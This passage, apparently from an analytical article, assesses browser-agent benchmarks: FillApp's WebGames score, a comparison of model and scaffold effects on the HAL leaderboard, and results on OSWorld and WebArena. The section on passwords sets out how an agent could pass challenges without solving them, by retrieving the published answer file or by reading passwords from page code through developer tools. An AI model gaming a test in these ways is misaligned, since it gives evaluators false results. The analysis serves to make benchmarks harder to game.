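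The scaffold keeps only the latest tree, because old ones would soon fill the model's input. With each action, the model writes a short note on what has happened and what it plans to do next. The scaffold keeps the last 40 to 50 steps in detail and summarises or discards older ones. A cheaper model trims very long pages, for example by cutting a list of 50 products to the first five.

The agent has many more tools than the models in Convergence's scaffold had. It can hover, drag, right-click, press keys, upload files, switch tabs, hold a click for a set time and view a page as it would look in print. It can also combine several actions in a single call. Vardanyan found that this cut the number of calls needed for a form with 28 fields from 38 to 10, and the time from 245 seconds to 105.

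He sorts the eight failures into three groups:

- **Vision (five challenges).** These include Slider Symphony, Color Harmony and Pixel Copy, which require exact positions, fine colour differences or copying a pattern.
- **Real-time play (two).** Brick Buster and Frog Crossing move too fast for the agent.
- **Fine control (one).** In Block Stack, the agent has to move the cursor in a particular direction at a controlled speed.

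Vardanyan considers the two arcade games too fast for current models, but agents that write code for the fast part of a game have since done better than this suggests. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) reports a 39.4% success rate for one such approach on 170 game tasks, or 38.2% if two false successes are counted as failures.

He also says that separate tool calls can't support the movement Block Stack requires. But *Realtime-Bench* (2026) lets an agent press the mouse button in one step, move the cursor over several later steps while watching the page change, and then let go. The movement would still be jerky with a slow model, so this might not be enough for Block Stack.

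Vardanyan reports the time and cost of one shopping challenge, in which the agent must find the cheapest products and add them to a basket. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the agent finished in 3.4 minutes for $0.15, with 43 actions in 23 calls. Convergence's human participants took about a minute and a half per challenge on average and earned about 35p for it, though this challenge is probably longer than most. The agent's figures come from a single successful run, so they don't include the cost of failing and trying again.

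The agent scored 85%, with a standard error of 5.0 points. That is 10.8 points below the human baseline, or about two standard errors. Proxy was 52.6 points below the baseline at release. However, the later agent's failures form a clear pattern, and rerunning it would probably not fix most of them.

### Was it the model or the scaffold?

Vardanyan's WebGames result isn't enough to support his conclusion that "model capability does not limit agent performance" and that the agent's architecture decides whether it succeeds. The result he compares it with came from a different model as well as a different scaffold. He says the agent used GPT-5.1 for the shopping task but doesn't name the model for the full set of 53 tasks. He also attributes the gap between the two results partly to the model's reasoning ability, and most of the remaining failures to the model's vision or speed.

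He was also scoring his own company's product, as Convergence did with Proxy. The print view and the option to hold a click are useful on ordinary websites, but they also suit the Print to Reveal and Button Hold challenges. If FillApp added either tool after watching its agent fail those challenges, the score partly reflects preparation for this test.

The extra actions can explain only a small part of the improvement over GPT-4o. At least seven of the original 51 challenges appeared to need an action that GPT-4o didn't have, and FillApp's agent still failed four of those seven. New actions therefore account for at most three more successes, or five if Tab Sync and File Credentials also needed them. If the 53-task version keeps the original 51 challenges and adds two, FillApp's agent solved at least 22 more of the original challenges than GPT-4o. At least 17 of those extra successes must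 come from a better model, a better view of the page or better notes, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

Princeton University's HAL leaderboard allows a cleaner comparison because it runs the same models in two scaffolds. The tasks come from Online Mind2Web, which has 300 of them on 136 live websites. The figures below are from HAL's *Online Mind2Web* and *Browser-Use* pages. SeeAct is a scaffold from academic research. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning the model does.

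| Model | Browser Use | SeeAct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% | +10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 39.3% | 30.3% | +9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% | +6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% | +3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, high | 39.3% | 36.7% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 26.7% | +2.3 |
| o3 | 29.0% | 39.0% | −10.0 |
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 42.3% | −10.3 |
| o4-mini, high | 20.0% | 32.0% | −12.0 |
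| o4-mini, low | 18.3% | 31.7% | −13.3 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 7.9 points on average. Each combination of model and scaffold ran only once, but the differences of nine points or more exceed two standard errors. Changing the model mattered at least as much, with scores ranging over 22 points in Browser Use and 16 in SeeAct.

The average over all ten rows is 32.2% for Browser Use and 33.4% for SeeAct, but the better scaffold depends on the model. The Claude models did better in Browser Use, while GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini did much better in SeeAct. Since a scaffold that suits one model can work poorly for another, it makes little sense to ask whether the model or the scaffold sets the limit for agents in general.

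*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), in which Xue and colleagues introduced Online Mind2Web, adds some evidence that the model matters. Human judges found that Anthropic's Claude Computer Use succeeded on about 30% of tasks with Claude 3.5 and 56.3% with Claude 3.7. That is a large gain from one version of a product to the next, though Anthropic may have improved the tools at the same time.

HAL doesn't rule out a much larger effect from FillApp's scaffold, because it compares two general-purpose scaffolds, neither of which has all of FillApp's tools. A direct test would run GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 in both Convergence's scaffold and FillApp's, on the same 53 challenges. If each challenge cost as much as the shopping task, a full run would cost about $8.

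### Where do agents stand on other tests?

Agents now score highly on several longer tests of browser and computer use. OSWorld tests whether an agent can carry out tasks in ordinary programs on a desktop computer. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives success rates of 78.9%, 85.3% and 88.6% for its small, medium and large models on the revised version, OSWorld-Verified.

The large model also completed 73.9% of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. It completed 76.3% of the tasks that involve a single website but, judging from these totals, only about 17 (35%) of the 48 that involve more than one. The report recommends more training on such tasks, where the agent has to carry requirements and intermediate results from one site to another.

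Results on live websites vary widely between tests. *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, compiled by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser services for agents, lists 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Online Mind2Web. On ClawBench, which tests whether agents can complete transactions on live websites, it lists only 6.5% for the same model and 33.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both tests measure the share of tasks completed, but they use different tasks, scaffolds and ways of judging success. The 93.0% also isn't comparable with HAL's figures, which come from older models in different scaffolds. HAL has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

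Agents have little room left to improve on WebVoyager. Steel.dev lists a result of 610 out of 615 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with a scaffold for controlling the browser. 28 of the original 643 tasks were excluded.

### Could an agent look up the passwords?

An agent could pass most of WebGames without solving anything if it found the list of passwords. Convergence published the tasks and their answers on Hugging Face under a licence that lets anyone copy them. According to the README, the WebGames website also had buttons for downloading the task file. The models in Convergence's own scaffold could search Google and open any web address, so they could have opened the file even at release. Models trained since February 2025 may also have seen the passwords during training.

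An agent might also get a password from a challenge's code without solving the challenge. WebGames has no server where passwords could be hidden, so the browser has to receive everything it needs to produce them. An agent that can open the developer tools or run its own scripts on the page might read the password there or trigger the code that reveals it, and the scorer would mark the answer correct.

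Some shortcuts are harder to classify. An accessibility tree can include text far below the visible part of a page. If the password in Scroll vertical is in the tree, an agent that reads the tree can report it without scrolling. That is a sensible way to read a long web page, but it avoids the scrolling that the challenge is supposed to test.

FillApp's 85% probably doesn't come from looking up answers. Vardanyan lists no tool for reading a page's code, and an agent with the full list of passwords should have passed Frog Crossing and Color Harmony, which FillApp failed. Its failures are the kind expected from an agent with slow reactions and imprecise vision. A score near 100% would be much harder to interpret, especially from an agent that can write code. Such an agent could legitimately win a fast game by writing code that reads the screen and times a key press, but if it had access to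 the page's code, it could also write code to extract the password.

A tester could reduce the problem by generating new passwords for each run and blocking access to the rest of the internet. That would make the published list and any memorised answers useless. An agent could still read the new password in the page's code, so the tester would also need to restrict the agent's tools and inspect a record of its actions. *Realtime-Bench* tells agents not to open source code or developer tools, reload the page or modify the game. This instruction makes the rules clear, but only a technical restriction or a check of the record can show that an agent followed them.

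### What happened to Convergence and the test?

When Salesforce announced its agreement to buy Convergence, it said the team and technology would help develop Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents in business. It also planned to build an AI research lab in London around the team. Salesforce did not disclose the price.

The original WebGames website used Convergence's own domain. The ICML version gives a new address on Cloudflare's web-hosting domain. Testers can run their own copy without either site, but they should report which version they used, since the versions with 51, 53 and 150 challenges are different tests.
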